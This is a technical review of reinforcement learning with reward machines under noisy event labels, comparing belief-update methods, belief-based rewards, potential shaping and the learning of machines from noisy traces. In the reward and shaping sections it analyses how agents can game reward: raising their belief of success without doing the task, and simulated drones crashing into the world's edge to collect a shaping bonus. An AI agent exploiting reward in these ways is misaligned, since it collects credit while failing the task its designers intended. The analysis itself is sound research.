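| Method | Detector output | Consistent in MDPs | Consistent in POMDPs in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholding | one label | yes | no |
| IBU | a probability for each label | yes | no |
| TDM | a probability for each machine state | yes | yes |

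Thresholding fails in POMDPs because it always outputs a single machine state, so it cannot represent an exact belief that gives two states probability 0.5 each.

The proof that TDM is consistent takes one line. The exact belief is a function of the history, so one can choose a detector that computes it. TDM uses its detector's output unchanged, so it is consistent almost by definition. The proof does not show that a network can learn the exact belief from 2,000 episodes or any other amount of data.

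Consistency also predicts the experimental results poorly. Gold Mining is an MDP, so all three methods are consistent there, yet thresholding and IBU fail. Kitchen and Traffic Light are POMDPs in which neither thresholding nor IBU can always return the exact belief, yet thresholding succeeds in Kitchen and IBU in Traffic Light.

### The four tasks

The main evidence for TDM is a comparison by Li and colleagues on four tasks:

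| Task | What the agent is unsure about | Labelled steps for training the detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | which cells yield gold | none |
| Traffic Light | the colour of the light when it reverses | 103,000 |
| Kitchen | which chores are already done | 397,000 |
| Colour Matching | which pillar has the named colour | 3.7 million |

The last three are deep-learning tasks. For each, the labelled steps came from 2,000 episodes with a random policy, and all the methods used equivalent data. Another 100 episodes were for tuning and 100 for testing. The agents in these tasks learned their policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm. In Gold Mining, the robot trained with Q-learning for 1 million steps.

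In Kitchen, the robot earns 1 if it leaves the house with all chores done, and loses 0.05 for opening the kitchen door and for each chore it performs. In Colour Matching, an instruction names one of 18 colours. The robot car earns 1 for touching the pillar of that colour and another 1 for then entering the portal, and loses 0.2 for touching a wrong pillar.

The comparison includes two further agents. The Oracle agent has access to the true labelling function. The memory-only agent does not use the reward machine and has to solve the task from its history; in the three deep-learning tasks, this agent is a recurrent version of PPO. The learning curves average eight runs.

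In Gold Mining, the method that Li and colleagues call TDM is IBU with the rule that counts each cell once, applied to the fixed estimates of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. It uses no trained network, so only the three deep-learning tasks test TDM as a learned predictor. A network trained on true machine states in Gold Mining could have learned where the gold was, which would have removed the uncertainty from the problem.

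### What the agents did

TDM came close to the Oracle agent in all four tasks, both in how fast it learned and in its final return. The memory-only agent made little progress in any of them. The results for thresholding and IBU depended on the task:

| Task | Thresholding | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | digs up nearby pyrite and takes it to the depot | digs repeatedly in the same cells, then goes to the depot | digs in several different cells, then goes to the depot |
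| Traffic Light | often reverses through a red light | faces the light and waits for green | faces the light and waits for green |
| Kitchen | enters the kitchen and does the remaining chores | wanders about outside the kitchen | enters the kitchen and does the remaining chores |
| Colour Matching | learns the task | learns the task | learns the task |

The pattern depends on whether an error makes the agent too optimistic or too cautious. Thresholding ignores an event if its probability is below the cut-off. In Kitchen, this makes the robot cautious, because it ignores the chance that a chore is already done and goes to check. In Traffic Light, the car ignores the chance that the light was red and takes the risk. In Gold Mining, the pyrite cell's probability of 0.6 is above the cut-off, so the robot overestimates its progress.

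IBU's inflated beliefs are harmful in Gold Mining and Kitchen, where the uncertain event counts as progress. In Traffic Light, an inflated belief in a violation would only make the car drive more cautiously.

The failure of the memory-only agent is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues attribute it to the missing task structure, but the other methods also had labelled data that this agent never received. All the recurrent networks also trained on stretches of only four steps. That may be enough for TDM's predictor to learn to detect and remember an event, because it has a correct answer to learn from at every step, but the memory-only agent has to connect an event with a reward that may arrive dozens of steps later.

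In 2026, Parac and colleagues also tested recurrent PPO, which relies on memory instead of a reward machine. They gave it the noisy detector outputs as well as the observations. It never solved their three OfficeWorld tasks reliably. In WaterWorld, where the agent has to touch moving balls of certain colours in the right order, it eventually solved one task, learned another much more slowly than the agents with reward machines, and made no progress on the longest.

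### How accurate the beliefs were

Li and colleagues also measured the beliefs directly on the 100 test episodes from a random policy. The score is the average log probability that a method gave to the true machine state, so 0 is perfect. When thresholding is wrong, it gives the true state probability 0, which would make the score negative infinity, so they set a floor at ln 0.01, or about −4.6. TDM had the best score in every task.

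These scores have no common scale, because even the exact belief scores below 0 when the agent lacks information. Simple arithmetic gives the expected scores for detectors that return the best possible estimates:

| Situation | Exact belief | Thresholding | IBU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, after 1 step in the foyer | −1.91 | −3.24 | −1.91 |
| Kitchen, after 4 steps in the foyer | −1.91 | −3.24 | −3.39 |
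| Kitchen, after 10 steps in the foyer | −1.91 | −3.24 | −4.32 |
| Traffic Light, just after reversing through once | −0.65 | −1.66 | −0.65 |

In the foyer, IBU starts with the exact belief, but by the fourth step it scores worse than thresholding. In Traffic Light, it matches the exact belief until a later look at the light provides new evidence.

A method could learn a good policy without predicting the machine state well. In Colour Matching, all three methods learned the task, but only TDM predicted the state well on these episodes. The test somewhat favoured TDM because the test episodes came from the same random policy as its training data.

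Li and colleagues also used GPT-4o, a vision-language model not trained for the task, as a detector in Traffic Light. They asked it for the colour of the cell containing the car. With thresholding and IBU, it was nearly as effective as a detector trained on true labels.

### Why true rewards did not correct the errors

All the agents trained on true rewards, which could have taught them to avoid such mistakes. They did not learn to do so, partly because of the inputs their policies received.

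In Gold Mining, the robot has six memory bits, m₁ to m₆, one for each cell with an estimate above 0. A bit shows whether the robot has already dug in that cell. The robot estimates the value of action a in cell x with belief b as

Q(x, b, m, a) = Σᵤ b(u) [Q₁(u) + Q₂(x, u, a) + ⅙ Σᵢ Q₃(x, u, mᵢ, a)].

As printed, the formula uses the same table Q₃ for all six bits. If the program does too, the last sum depends on how many cells the robot has dug in, but not on which ones. A thresholded robot carrying one piece of pyrite to the depot then has the same estimated values as one carrying one piece of gold, because both have û = u₁ and one bit set, although only the robot with gold will earn a reward there. The pyrite is closer, so it looks like the better choice. With a separate table for each bit, the robot could tell the two cases apart, and the true rewards could in principle correct the mistake.

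The belief can also carry this information, but only if it is higher when the robot really has gold:

| Where the robot has dug | Has gold | Thresholding | IBU | Counting each cell once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrite cell rated 0.6, once | no | u₁ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Pyrite cell rated 0.6, three times | no | u₁ | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Both pyrite cells, once each | no | u₁ | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| One gold cell, once | yes | u₁ | 0.80 | 0.80 |
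| Two gold cells, once each | yes | u₁ | 0.96 | 0.96 |

If the robot counts each cell once, a belief of 0.8 or more always means it has gold and a lower belief means it has none, so the true rewards can teach it to dig in more cells. Under IBU, pyrite alone can produce a belief of 0.94, which is higher than the belief after one real piece of gold. The count-once rule works partly because of the numbers in this map. If the detector had rated the pyrite cell at 0.9, a single dig there would have misled the count-once robot too.

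The Traffic Light policies had their own memory in 2024, so the thresholded car could in principle have learned that reversing leads to penalties. It often reversed anyway, and a likely reason is the way PPO assigns credit. PPO compares what happens after an action with the predictions of a second network, the critic. With the Traffic Light settings, a prediction error counts for about 8% less with each step between it and the action. If the critic's inputs give no sign of a possible violation, the error appears only when the car gets home. If that is 20 steps later, the error has about a fifth of its original weight. If the inputs include a belief of 0.36 in a violation, the critic can lower its prediction as soon as the car has reversed, and that drop counts against reversing at nearly full weight.

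In Kitchen, a robot that has finished the chores and returned to the foyer has much the same view as one that has only waited there. IBU also gives both a belief close to 1 that all the chores are done. Leaving earns the first robot a reward of 1, but the second gets it only if all three chores were done from the start, which happens in 1 of 27 episodes on average. The 2022 policy had only the view and IBU's beliefs as inputs, so it could not treat the two situations differently. The 2024 policy could have used its memory to do so, but the robot still stayed outside the kitchen. Entering also brings an immediate penalty of 0.05, while the reward comes only at the end.

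### What TDM requires

For a real robot, somebody would have to provide the true labels and machine states. Traffic Light and Kitchen also used more labelled data than the 2,000 episodes, because Li and colleagues kept training the detectors on labelled data from the improving policy. Colour Matching is the only task in which trained detectors stayed fixed while the policy learned, and all three methods succeeded there. The experiments therefore do not show that a predictor trained on a limited set of labels leads to better policies than thresholding or IBU.

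A TDM predictor outputs the states of one particular reward machine, so unlike a detector of propositions, it cannot be reused with a different machine. If the true labels were kept, an engineer can run the new machine over them to obtain its states without labelling the data again, but must still train a new predictor.

But the old episodes may contain few examples of the new task's later stages. If a random policy reaches a stage in one episode out of 500, then 2,000 episodes contain about four examples of it. Li and colleagues warn that TDM could perform poorly for this reason in real tasks where some transitions are very rare. A coffee detector is easier to train because every visit to a coffee machine provides an example, whatever the stage of the task.

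A detector that uses only the latest reading needs new base rates whenever the policy changes. In principle, TDM does not need this adjustment, because the probability of a machine state given the whole history, including the actions, is the same under every policy. But a network learns to predict this probability well only for the kinds of history in its training data, and a trained agent soon produces histories that a random agent almost never produces.

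### Tests since 2024

The evidence for TDM still comes from the group that proposed it. Parac and colleagues did not include TDM in their 2026 comparison, and neither did *RM-VLM* (2026), which compares thresholding and IBU with a new method on 12 tasks.

The new method updates the belief one step at a time, as IBU does, but it also considers how well each machine state explains the latest reading. Let σ̂ be the label that the detector reports. The new belief is

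b′(u′) ∝ Σ b(u) P(σ | u) P(σ̂ | σ),

where the sum runs over all machine states u and labels σ for which δᵤ(u, σ) = u′. P(σ | u) is the probability that σ is the true label in machine state u, and P(σ̂ | σ) follows from the detector's true and false positive rates. Suppose one machine state means that a drawer is already open. If the detector then reports a closed drawer, the belief in that machine state falls, which is impossible under IBU if no edge leads out of it.

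P(σ | u) can also express which propositions occur together. In an example from *RM-VLM*, an agent has to reach a red object on a grid where every object is either a circle or a triangle. The detector finds 90% of true propositions and reports 5% of false ones as true. The belief that the agent has reached a red object is 0.84 if the detector reports "red" and "circle", but only 0.06 if it reports "red" without a shape.

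In the experiments, a vision-language model labelled images from a grid, a 3D room and a simulated robot arm. On the grid and in the room, the labels were almost perfect and the choice of method made little difference. The robot arm had to deal with a drawer, a window, their locks and a cube. The model judged correctly whether the drawer was open in 75% of the images, and whether the window was fully open in only 59%. The success rates, averaged over five runs, were:

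| Robot arm task | Thresholding | IBU | New update | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and the window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

IBU was no better than thresholding on any of these tasks. The new update also used larger reward machines, with extra states for conditions such as "unlocked", so its advantage does not come from the formula alone.

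Another experiment in *RM-VLM* used the same machines for all methods and flipped each proposition at random. In the harder of two grid tasks, the agent had to visit six objects in a partly fixed order:

| Share of propositions flipped | Thresholding | IBU | New update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.5% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 2% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

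In the other task, which also required the agent to avoid triangles, IBU did better than thresholding at 2% noise (0.75 against 0.70) and at 5% (0.59 against 0.42).

IBU collapses in the harder task partly because this version ignores how rare the events are. If it gives every proposition even odds before each reading, then at 2% noise a negative reading still leaves a 2% probability that the proposition holds. Over 47 steps, the average episode length in the training data, its belief in an event that the detector never reported grows to 61%. With the true base rate of a red object on this grid, 2 cells in 64, that belief would reach about 3%. The result is therefore weaker evidence about versions of IBU that use base rates, such as that of Parac and colleagues.

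The new update needs far fewer labels than TDM, because a small labelled sample is enough to estimate the detector's error rates. However, at 5% noise, assuming twice the true error rate reduced success in the harder grid task from 0.52 to 0, while assuming half the true rate did no harm.

The update also still treats errors at different steps as independent. If the detector reports "red" without a shape ten times in a row, and P(σ | u) is the same before and after reaching the object, the belief that the agent has reached it rises from 0.06 to 0.47. This increase is correct for independent errors but not for one error that repeats. The noise experiment used independent random flips, so it did not test the new method on the repeated errors that TDM can learn to recognise.

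## Paying rewards and ending episodes on the strength of a belief

So far the belief over machine states has served only as an input to the policy. If nobody supplies true rewards, the agent can also use its belief to calculate rewards and decide when an episode ends. Parac and colleagues do both, so a mistaken belief can also affect what the agent learns by producing wrong rewards or ending episodes at the wrong time.

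### Where the reward comes from

The reward in training can come from one of three sources:

- **True rewards at every step.** Li and colleagues train their agents this way. False progress earns nothing, but somebody has to score every step or build a simulator that does.
- **A true signal at the end.** A supervisor reports only that the episode has ended and whether the agent succeeded.
- **The agent's belief.** The agent calculates its reward from the machine and the detector's outputs. Nobody has to score anything, but a false belief in success earns as much as a correct one.

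For some tasks, a true signal at the end of an episode gives the agent as much information as true rewards at every step. Parac and colleagues' agent could work out its true reward at every step from the end signal, because the reward is 0 except at success and dead ends. An agent in Traffic Light could not do this, because the car also earns a reward for picking up the package halfway through.

Parac and colleagues still train the policy on rewards that come from the belief. Their algorithm uses the true signal to end the episode and to help decide when the agent should learn a new machine, but not to calculate the reward.

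### The expected reward

An agent that is sure of neither the machine state u nor the label σ can average the machine's reward δᵣ(u, σ) over all the combinations:

r̃ = Σ P(σ) b(u) δᵣ(u, σ),

where the sum runs over all machine states u and labels σ. This works for any reward machine. For rewards of 1, −1 and 0, Parac and colleagues prove that it reduces to

r̃ = [b′(acc) − b(acc)] − [b′(rej) − b(rej)],

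where acc and rej are the accepting and rejecting states, b is the belief before the step and b′ the belief after it. The reward is the change in the belief of success minus the change in the belief of failure.

We can prove this by tracking the probability through one update. No label leads out of the accepting state, so the belief already there stays. No edge leads there from the rejecting state, so any increase must have come from the working states during this step. That increase is the probability that the machine has just given a reward of 1. The same argument applies to the rejecting state and the reward of −1.

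In the short Coffee episode with 99% accurate sensors, the first move raises the belief that the agent has coffee to 0.65 but earns only 0.0001, because this machine rewards only the finished task. When the agent reaches the office and the office sensor fires, the probability that it is there is 0.48. The belief that it has finished the task rises to about 0.65 × 0.48 = 0.31, and the true signal ends the episode. The agent has completed the task correctly but receives about 0.31 instead of 1.

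### What an episode's rewards add up to

Without discounting, the beliefs in the middle of an episode cancel out. Each one counts once as the belief after a step and once, with the opposite sign, as the belief before the next. The total is the net change from the first belief b₀ to the last belief b_T:

[b_T(acc) − b₀(acc)] − [b_T(rej) − b₀(rej)].

Parac and colleagues do not state this sum, but it follows directly from their formula. It implies that an agent can gain by raising its belief of success without doing the task. Suppose that the office sensor is perfect and that 80% of coffee detections are correct, as in the noisiest of their main tests on the Coffee task:

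| What happens before the agent enters the office | Total belief reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| One correct detection of coffee | 0.80 | 1 |
| Three correct detections at the same coffee machine | 0.99 | 1 |
| One false detection | 0.80 | 0 |
| No detection and no coffee | about 0 | 0 |

A reward of 0.80 for a single detection matches the true reward on average, because 80% of such detections are correct. If the belief were the exact probability given everything the agent had observed, belief rewards and true rewards would have the same expected total under every policy. The agent can gain extra reward only where its belief is wrong, and under IBU the belief is too high whenever an error repeats. For example, if the detector always mistook a poster for a coffee machine, the agent would receive 0.80 after one reading of the poster and 0.99 after three.

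Discounting limits this incentive but does not remove it. Parac and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99, so waiting for two more readings reduces the reward by 2% but raises the belief from 0.80 to 0.99. If the sensor fires each time, waiting is the best plan under the belief reward. At a real coffee machine, the only harm from waiting is a short delay.

The harm would be greater in Li and colleagues' Kitchen task, because belief rewards would make waiting in the foyer the best choice. After ten steps there under IBU, the robot's belief that all three chores are done is about 0.95, so leaving would earn 0.95, although all three are done in only 1 episode in 27. A robot that goes in and cleans loses 0.05 for the door and an average of 0.10 for doing two chores, so it earns at most 0.85 on average.

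The agents in the 2026 study train on discounted belief rewards plus shaping, but the learning curves show the undiscounted return without shaping. Parac and colleagues do not specify whether that return counts true rewards or belief rewards. If an episode ends when the agent has a belief of 0.6 that it has succeeded but it has not, the episode counts as 0.6 under belief rewards and 0 under true rewards.

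### Shaping with a belief

Parac and colleagues also use potential-based shaping. A potential Φ(u) gives each machine state a number that is higher the closer the state is to success. The potential of a belief is the average, Φ(b) = Σ b(u) Φ(u), and each step earns an extra

γΦ(b′) − Φ(b).

They define a state's potential as the number of machine states minus the number of edges on the shortest path from that state to the accepting state. The Coffee machine has four states, so its accepting state has a potential of 4. Both working states have a potential of 3 because each is one edge from the accepting state, including u₀, which the label {coffee, office} connects to it directly. The rejecting state has no path to the accepting state, so its potential is −∞, which they replace in practice with a large negative number.

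In their example, γ is 0.9. The agent is at first certain that the reward machine is in u₀, then assigns probability 0.5 to u₁ and 0.5 to the accepting state. The potential rises from 3 to 3.5, so the extra reward is 0.9 × 3.5 − 3 = 0.15. The belief reward for the same step is 0.5, so the agent receives 0.65 in total.

Shaping preserves the optimal policies because its rewards also cancel out. Over T steps, their discounted sum is

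γᵀΦ(b_T) − Φ(b₀).

The agent cannot influence Φ(b₀), because it has not acted yet. If the other term vanishes, shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *PlatoLTL*, set out what this argument requires. They train simulated robots on temporal-logic tasks with true labels, but the conditions are the same for a belief:

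- The potential must be bounded, so that γᵀΦ(b_T) shrinks to 0 in an endless episode.
- If the episode ends, the final potential must be 0. Otherwise the leftover term depends on when and how the agent finished.
- The shaping must use the same discount factor as the return, and the potential function must not change during an episode.

Replacing a potential of −∞ with a finite value makes the potential bounded, but it can make shaping very sensitive to small beliefs. If Parac and colleagues' program used 100 as the distance from the rejecting state, moving 1% of the belief from u₀ to that state would lower the potential by 0.99, almost as much as the reward for success.

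They also do not mention setting the final potential to 0, and in their example the accepting state keeps a potential of 4. If an episode ends with that potential, a success after 10 steps adds 3.6 and one after 100 steps adds 1.5, both more than the reward for the task. This favours any quick ending with a high belief of success, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Setting the final potential to 0 can cause problems early in training. Cloete and colleagues tried Toro Icarte and colleagues' shaping method on two simulated drones. Its potentials are negative, so the reset to 0 gives the agent a positive reward at the end of every episode, whatever the outcome. The agents first learned to crash the drones into the edge of the world, and they needed about 10 million steps to catch up with agents trained without shaping. With Parac and colleagues' positive potentials, the reset would give a negative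 reward instead. An agent that was certain it was in u₁ when it finished the Coffee task would receive 1 − 3 = −2 on its last step.

Even when all the conditions hold, shaping preserves only the optimum of the reward it is added to. If that reward comes from the belief, any incentive to inflate the belief remains. The belief reward has the form of a shaping reward with γ = 1 and the potential b(acc) − b(rej), but it lacks the reset at the end that would remove the leftover term, and that term is the agent's entire reward.

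### The effect of shaping in experiments

In 2024, Parać and colleagues trained agents on the Coffee task with noisy coffee, office and decoration sensors, with and without shaping. Shaping greatly reduced the number of episodes the agents needed and improved their final performance, and the benefit grew with the noise. They attribute this to the extra rewards, which improve the agent's value estimates sooner and also lead an agent with a wrong machine to follow it, quickly producing episodes that contradict that machine.

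The 2026 study found a smaller effect. Shaping again sped up learning on the Coffee task and gave slightly higher returns, but both groups reached similar final performance, and the benefit hardly changed with the noise. In every case, the agents needed to learn a machine only once. Parac and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of episodes they collected before learning the first machine, which left less need for shaping to expose wrong machines. They also replaced the table of action values with a neural network, so comparing the two studies does not isolate the cause.

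They attribute the faster learning to the extra reward for completing part of the task. This explanation cannot apply to the handcrafted Coffee machine, because u₀ and u₁ have the same potential and fetching coffee earns nothing extra. It can apply to a learned machine that lacks the direct edge from u₀ to the accepting state. In that machine, the potential of u₀ would be one lower than that of u₁, and with γ = 0.99 an agent certain that it had fetched coffee would earn almost a full point extra.

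### Ending an episode at one half

In the 2026 algorithm, an episode ends when the true signal arrives, when the episode reaches the step limit, or when the beliefs in the accepting and rejecting states add up to at least 0.5. The 2024 version instead ended the episode when the most likely machine state was terminal. A belief of 0.4 in u₀ and 0.3 in each terminal state therefore ends the episode only under the 2026 rule.

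Such a rule is useful for an agent that has to decide for itself when it has finished. But here the agent also has the true end signal, so while the episode continues, the correct probability of being in a terminal state is 0. Suppose a false detection has given the agent a belief of 0.8 in u₁, and it enters the office. If no end signal arrives, it should be certain that it is in u₀. The update does not use this information and moves the 0.8 into the accepting state. The agent earns a reward of 0.8, and the rule ends the episode.

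The rule helps to explain why agents with the handcrafted Coffee machine did worse than agents with a learned one when all three sensors were noisy. The result is surprising because Parac and colleagues had included the handcrafted machine as an upper bound. They attribute it to belief building up more slowly in the accepting state with the learned machine, which caused fewer false endings and made the policy easier to learn.

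The leak grows with the time the agent spends wandering. If 80% of detections are correct, then in a cell with neither coffee nor an office, the detector gives coffee an average probability of about 0.4% and the office about 0.2%. Ignoring decorations, an agent that visited only such cells would have an average belief of success of about 3% after 100 steps and 38% after 500. The leak therefore matters most early in training, when episodes are long.

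The belief that the agent has failed should build up even faster, because decorations are more common. If they occupy 6 of the 108 cells, then each time the sensor detects no decoration, there is still about a 0.09% probability that the agent is on one, which adds up to 35% over 500 steps. A single false detection moves 80% of the remaining belief into the rejecting state and ends the episode immediately. But this happens with any machine that has the same decoration edges, so it does not by itself explain the learned machine's advantage.

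A machine that is correct for true labels may therefore not be the best one to use when labels are uncertain. It is unclear how far this holds beyond the 0.5 rule, because the experiments did not test a higher cut-off or an update that rules out the terminal states while the episode continues. Either might remove the handcrafted machine's disadvantage.

### Potentials that depend on the surroundings

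Parac and colleagues' potential depends only on the machine state, so it cannot guide the agent towards the coffee machine before the belief changes. Cloete and colleagues add this guidance with a potential that also measures how close the agent is to its current goal, such as the distance between a robot's gripper and a cube. On their robot arm tasks, this potential raised success rates from near zero to 76–97%. They do not settle how to evaluate it when the agent has only a belief about the state of its task, but mention the expected value as one possibility.

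The expected value would still satisfy the conditions for preserving the optimal policies, provided that the potential is bounded and ends at 0, but it might not guide the agent well. Suppose the agent is in a corridor with the coffee machine at one end and the office at the other, and believes with probability 0.65 that it has coffee. If the potential falls by 1 for each step of distance from the current goal, a step towards the office changes the expected potential by 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3. The agent therefore gets a net reward for each step towards the office and a penalty for turning back to check.

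An average also gives no expected reward for resolving the uncertainty, apart from the effect of discounting. If the belief is accurate, a new reading may raise or lower the potential, but the expected change is zero.

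## Learning the reward machine itself from noisy labels

A person who can describe a task's stages can write its reward machine by hand. Otherwise the agent has to learn the machine from its own episodes. Wrong labels are then more harmful, because they distort the evidence used to learn the machine as well as the agent's belief about the machine's current state.

### Revising the machine after every contradiction

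Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, assume true labels and learn the machine and the policy together:

1. The agent plays an episode using its current machine and records the labels and the true rewards.
2. If the machine would have given different rewards for those labels, the agent stores the episode permanently as a counterexample.
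3. A SAT solver, a program that looks for yes-or-no values that make a logical formula true, searches for a machine that reproduces the rewards of every stored counterexample. It tries one state, then two, and so on, so it finds the smallest such machine.
4. The agent discards its action values and starts learning a policy for the new machine.

Xu and colleagues prove that this loop converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 if episodes are long enough. In one test, a simulated car had to reach its destination while obeying right-of-way rules. The method learned an optimal policy within 100,000 steps, while the comparison methods still earned almost no reward after two million.

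Furelos-Blanco and Law (2020), in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar method called ISA. It replaces the SAT solver with a program that learns logical rules, and compares outcomes (success, dead end or neither) instead of rewards. The earlier *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that ISA reaches the correct machine, or an equivalent one, after finitely many revisions. This holds because there are finitely many candidate machines and, when the labels are true, a counterexample never rules out the correct one.

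A wrong label can rule out the correct machine. Suppose the coffee sensor gives a false alarm, and the agent then passes location A and enters the office. The episode continues because the agent has no coffee. With empty labels omitted, the recorded trace is ⟨{coffee}, {A}, {office}⟩. The correct Coffee machine would accept this trace, so the learner has to replace that machine, perhaps with one in which passing A cancels the coffee. If the agent later fetches real coffee, passes A and succeeds, it records the same trace with the opposite outcome, and no deterministic machine fits both episodes.

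False alarms are common even with an accurate sensor. An episode of 500 steps has about a 90% chance of at least one false alarm when 80% of coffee detections are correct, and about a 65% chance when 90% are correct.

### Turning noisy traces into weighted examples

In 2024, Parać and colleagues introduced Prob-IRM, a method that can leave some episodes unexplained. They substantially extended it in 2026. Like ISA, it uses a logic learner called ILASP, but it gives each example a finite penalty that the learner incurs if its machine gets that example wrong.

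ILASP needs definite traces, so Prob-IRM samples ten from each episode. It draws each proposition at each step as true or false with the detector's probability, then removes empty labels and merges identical neighbours. Suppose an agent succeeds at the Coffee task, its coffee detection is 80% likely to be correct, and the office sensor is perfect. About eight of the ten samples are ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩ and two are ⟨{office}⟩. All ten count as successes, because the true end signal is certain. Prob-IRM also adds the beginnings of successful and dead-end traces as examples, marked as incomplete.

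The sampling treats steps as independent, as IBU does, so repeated readings in the same cell inflate the share of samples that contain coffee.

The penalty for each distinct trace is

penalty = (1 / n) × (k + 0.25 × m),

where n is the number of examples with the same outcome, k is how often the trace came up in sampling, and m is how often it came from the current machine. The factor 1/n gives successes, dead ends and incomplete traces equal weight overall. Without it, the first machines on the Coffee task contained only the rule about avoiding decorations, because a random agent hits a decoration more often than it delivers coffee.

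Prob-IRM scales the penalties to a total of 3,200 points and discards examples with penalties below 2. If all three outcomes occur and no examples come from the current machine, the examples for each outcome share about 1,067 points. When a fifth of the successful samples are ⟨{office}⟩, that trace adds 213 points in favour of a machine that requires only a visit to the office. The correct machine beats the office-only machine only if traces in which the agent entered the office without coffee and the episode continued carry more than about 213 points. A noisier coffee sensor raises this threshold.

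A trained agent keeps taking the same successful route, so its new traces rarely show what happens if it skips a step. Prob-IRM therefore adds examples from the current machine by listing the paths through it and taking every subsequence of each path. The path coffee, office gives ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩ as a successful example and ⟨{coffee}⟩ and ⟨{office}⟩ as incomplete ones. With these examples, agents learned substantially faster on the longest WaterWorld task at 80% confidence. If the current machine is wrong, it also produces examples that support its errors, but the factor of 0.25 limits their influence.

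### Dropping an example to keep the machine simple

ILASP looks for the machine with the lowest score. Each rule in the machine adds to the score, and so does the penalty of each example the machine gets wrong. In one experiment, Parac and colleagues had each edge add 2 and each condition on an edge add 1. A simplified Coffee machine without decorations has two edges with one condition each, so its rules add 6.

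Suppose the misleading trace ⟨{coffee}, {A}, {office}⟩ is in the data as an incomplete example with a penalty of 2. To fit it, the learner could add an edge from u₁ back to u₀ for labels that contain A but not office. This edge has two conditions, so it costs 4:

| Machine | Cost of rules | Penalty for the misleading trace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| The same, but A cancels the coffee | 10 | 0 | 10 |

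The learner chooses the simpler machine and ignores the trace. With a penalty of 5, the scores would be 11 and 10, and the learner would add the false rule.

With these weights, simplicity alone filters out only very rare errors, because 4 points are about 0.1% of the default total of 3,200. A rule that fits a more frequent error is usually rejected only if it contradicts correct traces that carry more weight. If successful agents often pass A with real coffee, the false rule gets all those successes wrong, but if they never pass A, the data don't contradict it.

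Lowering the total makes simplicity matter more, but on the CoffeeMail task, where the agent must collect coffee and mail before going to the office, totals of 100 and 200 produced machines too simple to solve the task reliably.

Xu and colleagues can start the search with one state and stop at the first machine that fits every example. With finite penalties, such a search could stop too early, because a small machine can be accepted without fitting all the examples. Prob-IRM therefore allows up to ten states from the start.

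### Deciding when to relearn

A single contradictory episode is no longer a reason to change the machine. Prob-IRM instead checks how much probability the agent's final belief gave to the true outcome. The error for an episode is the cross-entropy, which here is −ln of that probability:

| Final belief in the true outcome | Error |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.31 | 1.17 |

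The agent relearns the machine when the average error since the last attempt exceeds 0.6, but only after a minimum number of episodes. It adopts the new machine only if that machine has a better ILASP score than the current one, and then starts a new policy from scratch.

This comparison of scores is needed because even a correct machine can exceed the threshold. If a task requires three events and the agent is 80% sure of each, its final belief in success is 0.8³ = 0.51, which gives an error of 0.67. On CoffeeMail, thresholds from 0 to 2 led to similar performance, which Parac and colleagues attribute largely to this comparison.

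### Results in OfficeWorld and WaterWorld

Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on three OfficeWorld tasks, with five sets of ten random maps each, and three WaterWorld tasks, with five random starts each. They compared it with ISA, recurrent PPO and agents that had a correct handmade reward machine. They set the sensor confidence, the probability that a detection is correct, to 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8.

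| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA without noise | ISA with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | matches the handmade machine | good | much worse |
| CoffeeMail | close to the handmade machine | good | worse than on Coffee |
| VisitABCD: visit A, B, C and D in order | succeeds at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | good | does not converge |
| RGB: touch red, green and blue in order | close to the handmade machine | good | much worse |
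| RG-B: red before green, blue at any time | matches the handmade machine | good | worse |
| RGBC: red, green, blue and cyan in order | succeeds at all three levels | fails | fails |

Prob-IRM usually needed more training than an agent given the handmade machine because it had to learn a machine first. One difficult random seed caused the weaker result on VisitABCD at 0.8. Recurrent PPO solved only some of the WaterWorld tasks and none of the OfficeWorld tasks reliably.

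These tests had noise only in the sensors for the first required events. The comparison with ISA on RGBC is also weak evidence about the effect of noise, because ISA failed there even with perfect labels, although its developers had reported good results. Parac and colleagues attribute this failure to their own training set-up, which adds all the contradictory episodes from a batch at once and makes the learning problem too large for ISA to finish in time. The same set-up may have worsened ISA's results on the noisy tasks.

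With 80% confidence, agents did well on tasks with sequences of up to three locations, began to struggle at four and did far worse at five. Parac and colleagues explain that error-free successful traces become exponentially rarer as the sequence gets longer. If each event survives sampling with probability 0.8, the share of samples that contain every event falls from 51% for three locations to 41% for four and 33% for five. This decline is gradual, so other difficulties probably also hurt performance, such as the time an untrained agent needs to complete a long sequence even once.

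In the test with trained classifiers instead of random sensor errors, the average F1 score was 0.94 for coffee but only 0.59 for decorations. Prob-IRM scored only slightly below the handmade machine, and both fell short of the optimum, so most of the shortfall came from acting on poor labels rather than from learning the wrong machine. In the earlier test with noisy coffee, office and decoration sensors, the learned machine did better than the handmade one.

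ILASP's average share of the total run time was small except on VisitABCD:

| Task | Confidence 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Highest single run at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | <0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| CoffeeMail | 0.02% | 0.21% | 0.31% | 0.96% |
| VisitABCD | 0.18% | 1.75% | 27.14% | 75.42% |
| RGB | 0.05% | 0.23% | 2.40% | 7.10% |
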